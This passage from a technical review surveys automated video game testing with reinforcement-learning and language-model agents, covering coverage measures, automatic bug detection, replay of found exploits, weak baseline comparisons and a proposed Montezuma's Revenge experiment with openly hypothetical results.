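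A restart must put the character in a valid state. Gordillo and colleagues restart agents only at points where the character was standing on something, so that none starts in mid-air. If a program restores the character's position but not the state of doors or quests, agents may also reach combinations of position and game state that no player could. Testers would then see bugs that disappear when someone plays from the beginning.

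### Log coverage, but count bugs separately

Coverage measures how much of a game the agents have visited. It shows testers which areas still need attention, but an agent that covers more of the map doesn't necessarily find more bugs. Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022), in *CCPT*, measured both on a map with planted bugs. They recorded six human demonstrations for each of four places that are hard to reach, then trained agents with the reward

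R = αc + (1 − α)m + e.

Here c is an RND bonus, m is a reward for imitating the demonstrations, and e is the reward for reaching the goal. In the full method, the program draws α at random between 0 and 1 for every episode and shows it to the agent, so the same agent learns to stay close to the demonstrations when α is low and to explore when it is high.

| Method | States visited | Bugs found | Bugs flagged automatically |
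|---|---|---|---|
| Random α | 1.91 million | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 1.14 million | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only (α = 0) | 0.84 million | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity only (α = 1) | 2.39 million | 10 | 3 |

The agents with only curiosity visited 25% more states than those with a random α but found three fewer bugs. The demonstrations probably kept the other agents near the four goals, where they had more chances to find an unintended way in.

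A bug can also depend on an action that an agent never tries, even in a place it visits often. Celemin added a "ghost wall" that looked solid but let characters through. Agents that navigate well avoid walls, so the system made them act randomly more often in unfamiliar areas. This raised coverage only from 2.43 to 2.52 times that of a simple baseline, averaged over 20 one-hour runs, but in the ghost wall test the agents went through the wall many more times.

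*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025) describes how its language-model tester, TITAN, froze an online role-playing game by using an on-screen button that led to a faulty menu transition. A position map would not have distinguished using the button from other ways of performing the same action.

Even so, many studies report only coverage. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) compared a group of cooperating curious agents with a single one. The group achieved higher coverage on three measures and took less time, but this doesn't show how many extra bugs it would find.

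### Detect failures automatically

Agents produce far more play than people can watch, so the program has to flag suspicious events itself. The table gives a check for each of four common failures and a reason it might raise a false alarm.

| Failure | Check | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Falling through or leaving the map | The character crosses a boundary or is far from the navigation mesh | The mesh leaves out a place that players may visit |
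| Getting stuck | Unusually many attempts end at the same point | The designers put a trap there |
| Crash or freeze | The game stops responding | A level takes a long time to load |
| Forbidden shortcut | The agent reaches a goal by a route unlike the demonstrations | The route is unusual but allowed |

Lu and colleagues mark every position more than 3 metres from the mesh. On their small map, this revealed a badly configured wall that let agents climb it and fall off the edge of the world. This threshold can miss smaller gaps, but a lower one would produce more false alarms.

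Gordillo and colleagues' boundary check also detected a physics exploit that nobody had planted. Agents got stuck between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into the sky. The researchers also looked for points where unusually many attempts ended. They found every place where they had deliberately made the character get stuck, and an accidental gap between two platforms.

Shortcuts are harder to detect because the program needs a reference for the intended route. Sestini and colleagues use the curiosity module, which gives a low bonus to routes close to the demonstrations because they have become familiar. Among successful attempts with α of at least 0.5, they flag those with a high average bonus. The curiosity-only agents had no demonstrations to compare with, which helps explain why the program flagged only 3 of their 10 bugs.

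Wuji, a 2019 game-testing tool that combines evolutionary algorithms with reinforcement learning, uses four kinds of automatic check. Its developers based these checks on 1,349 real bugs, according to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026). The checks should work well for familiar failures but may miss new kinds of exploit.

### Replay the bugs and let people sort them

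To reproduce a bug, testers need the starting state and every input that followed. Storing all of this can take too much space, so Gordillo and colleagues save a path only when it crosses a boundary at a point clearly different from earlier crossings. If the attempt began at a restart point, testers should also replay the full route from the normal start to confirm that a player could get there.

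Maniar and Banatt turn successful attempts into scripts that can run on later versions of the game without a language model. One script completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes. Some early scripts failed because they relied on the recorded position of a moving character or on an item being in a particular inventory slot. The program therefore runs each script and repairs it until it works.

After a developer fixes a bug, running the search again is a weak test of the fix. Fuchs and colleagues ran their search with two seeds, and each run found strategies that the other missed. If a search finds an exploit half of the time, a failed fix has a 50% chance of going unnoticed in one new run and about a 3% chance in five. Rerunning an old agent is also unreliable, because a slight change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can make the agent fail even if the bug remains. Fuchs and colleagues recommend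 that a person try the original strategy again.

People also have to decide which discoveries are bugs. A shot that nearly always scores might expose a flaw in the goalkeeper, or it might reward skilful play. To keep the results relevant to players, Fuchs and colleagues let agents act only every five frames and smoothed their stick movements. Without such limits, testers could spend their time on exploits that require superhuman reactions.

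### Which bugs did the baselines find?

Agents can find planted bugs without a novelty bonus or other directed exploration when the reward leads towards them. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) used PPO agents that gained reward for approaching a goal and lost it for moving away. The agents always started in the same places. They learned to walk through a wall that had no collision detection, and on a similar map they got stuck in all five planted traps. A scripted character that followed the navigation mesh never used the gap in the wall, because the mesh did not include that route.

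Sestini and colleagues used a much sparser reward on a larger map. Their full method, which included curiosity, found 13 bugs, while their imitation-only agents found 1. But the imitation-only agents lost reward when they strayed from the demonstrations, which discouraged them from taking unfamiliar routes, so their result is a poor guide to how ordinary agents with only the goal reward would do. The researchers expected such ordinary agents to reach a goal very rarely, so curiosity was probably necessary for many of the 13 bugs, but they did not report a test of this or the variation between runs.

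The other comparisons provide less evidence about finding bugs. Using Go-Explore, Lu and colleagues consistently found both planted bugs on their small map, in runs of 200,000 steps with four seeds. They compared its coverage with that of RND and random play, but don't report whether those methods also found the bugs. Gordillo and colleagues also compared their agents with random agents only on coverage. The random agents could not reach any bug beyond the rocks or the bridge in the time they had, but bugs in open areas may have been easy for both kinds of agent to find.

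Luo and colleagues report that Wuji found three previously unknown bugs that developers confirmed, but other researchers have had difficulty checking the method. The review *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) describes the test game as undisclosed, and *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) left Wuji out of its comparison because the program was unavailable even on request.

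Another gap is that the studies with planted bugs give totals at the end of training, but not how long each method took to trigger each bug. Readers therefore can't tell whether a baseline would have found a missed bug with another hour of training, or whether it took ten times as long as another method to find the same bug.

### An experiment to settle a disputed case

The disappearing-key bug in Montezuma's Revenge would suit a more decisive experiment, because it is unclear whether finding it required directed exploration, and Mhammedi and Cohan have already written a detector for it. Planting triggers in the same game would show how far each method can reach.

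Researchers could plant the same short sequence of actions, such as two jumps followed by a step to the left, as a trigger one, three, five and seven rooms from the start. The software around the emulator would log each success but give no points, so that the triggers don't distract agents from the rest of the game. Since the sequence is always the same, differences in success between the triggers should mostly reflect their distance from the start.

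The same PPO agent would then train under four conditions: with an RND bonus, with restarts from rarely visited states, with both, and with neither. The combined condition is needed because the two aids may interfere with each other, as they did on Lu and colleagues' large map. With 30 seeds per condition and a billion frames per run, the 120 runs would use 120 billion frames, a little over twice as many as Salimans and Chen used for their single successful agent.

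The main outcome of each run is the number of frames before the agent first performs each trigger. Runs in which the agent never performs a trigger must stay in the analysis, because leaving them out would make a method that rarely succeeds look fast. The results in the table are invented, and each cell shows the median over all 30 runs.

| Trigger | Neither | Bonus | Restarts | Both | Verdict on directed exploration |
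|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One room away | 3 million | 3 million | 4 million | 3 million | Played no part |
| Three rooms away | 400 million | 60 million | 50 million | 40 million | Hastened the discovery |
| Seven rooms away | Never, in 30 runs | 700 million | 300 million | 350 million | Necessary within a billion frames |

If the key bug gave results like those in the second row, directed exploration would only have helped this agent find it sooner. If none of the 30 ordinary runs found the bug, their chance of success could still be as high as 9.5% per run (the 95% upper bound). With 30 seeds, a standard test would usually detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 60%, but would miss a rise from 40% to 60% about two times in three.

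The logs should also record how often agents repeat the key trick, and some ordinary agents should start in the right room with a key. This would separate the difficulty of getting into position for the trick from the difficulty of learning it.

A studio could run a smaller version on its own maps. Each run on Lu and colleagues' small map took about half an hour, so at that speed one machine could complete 120 runs in about 60 hours.
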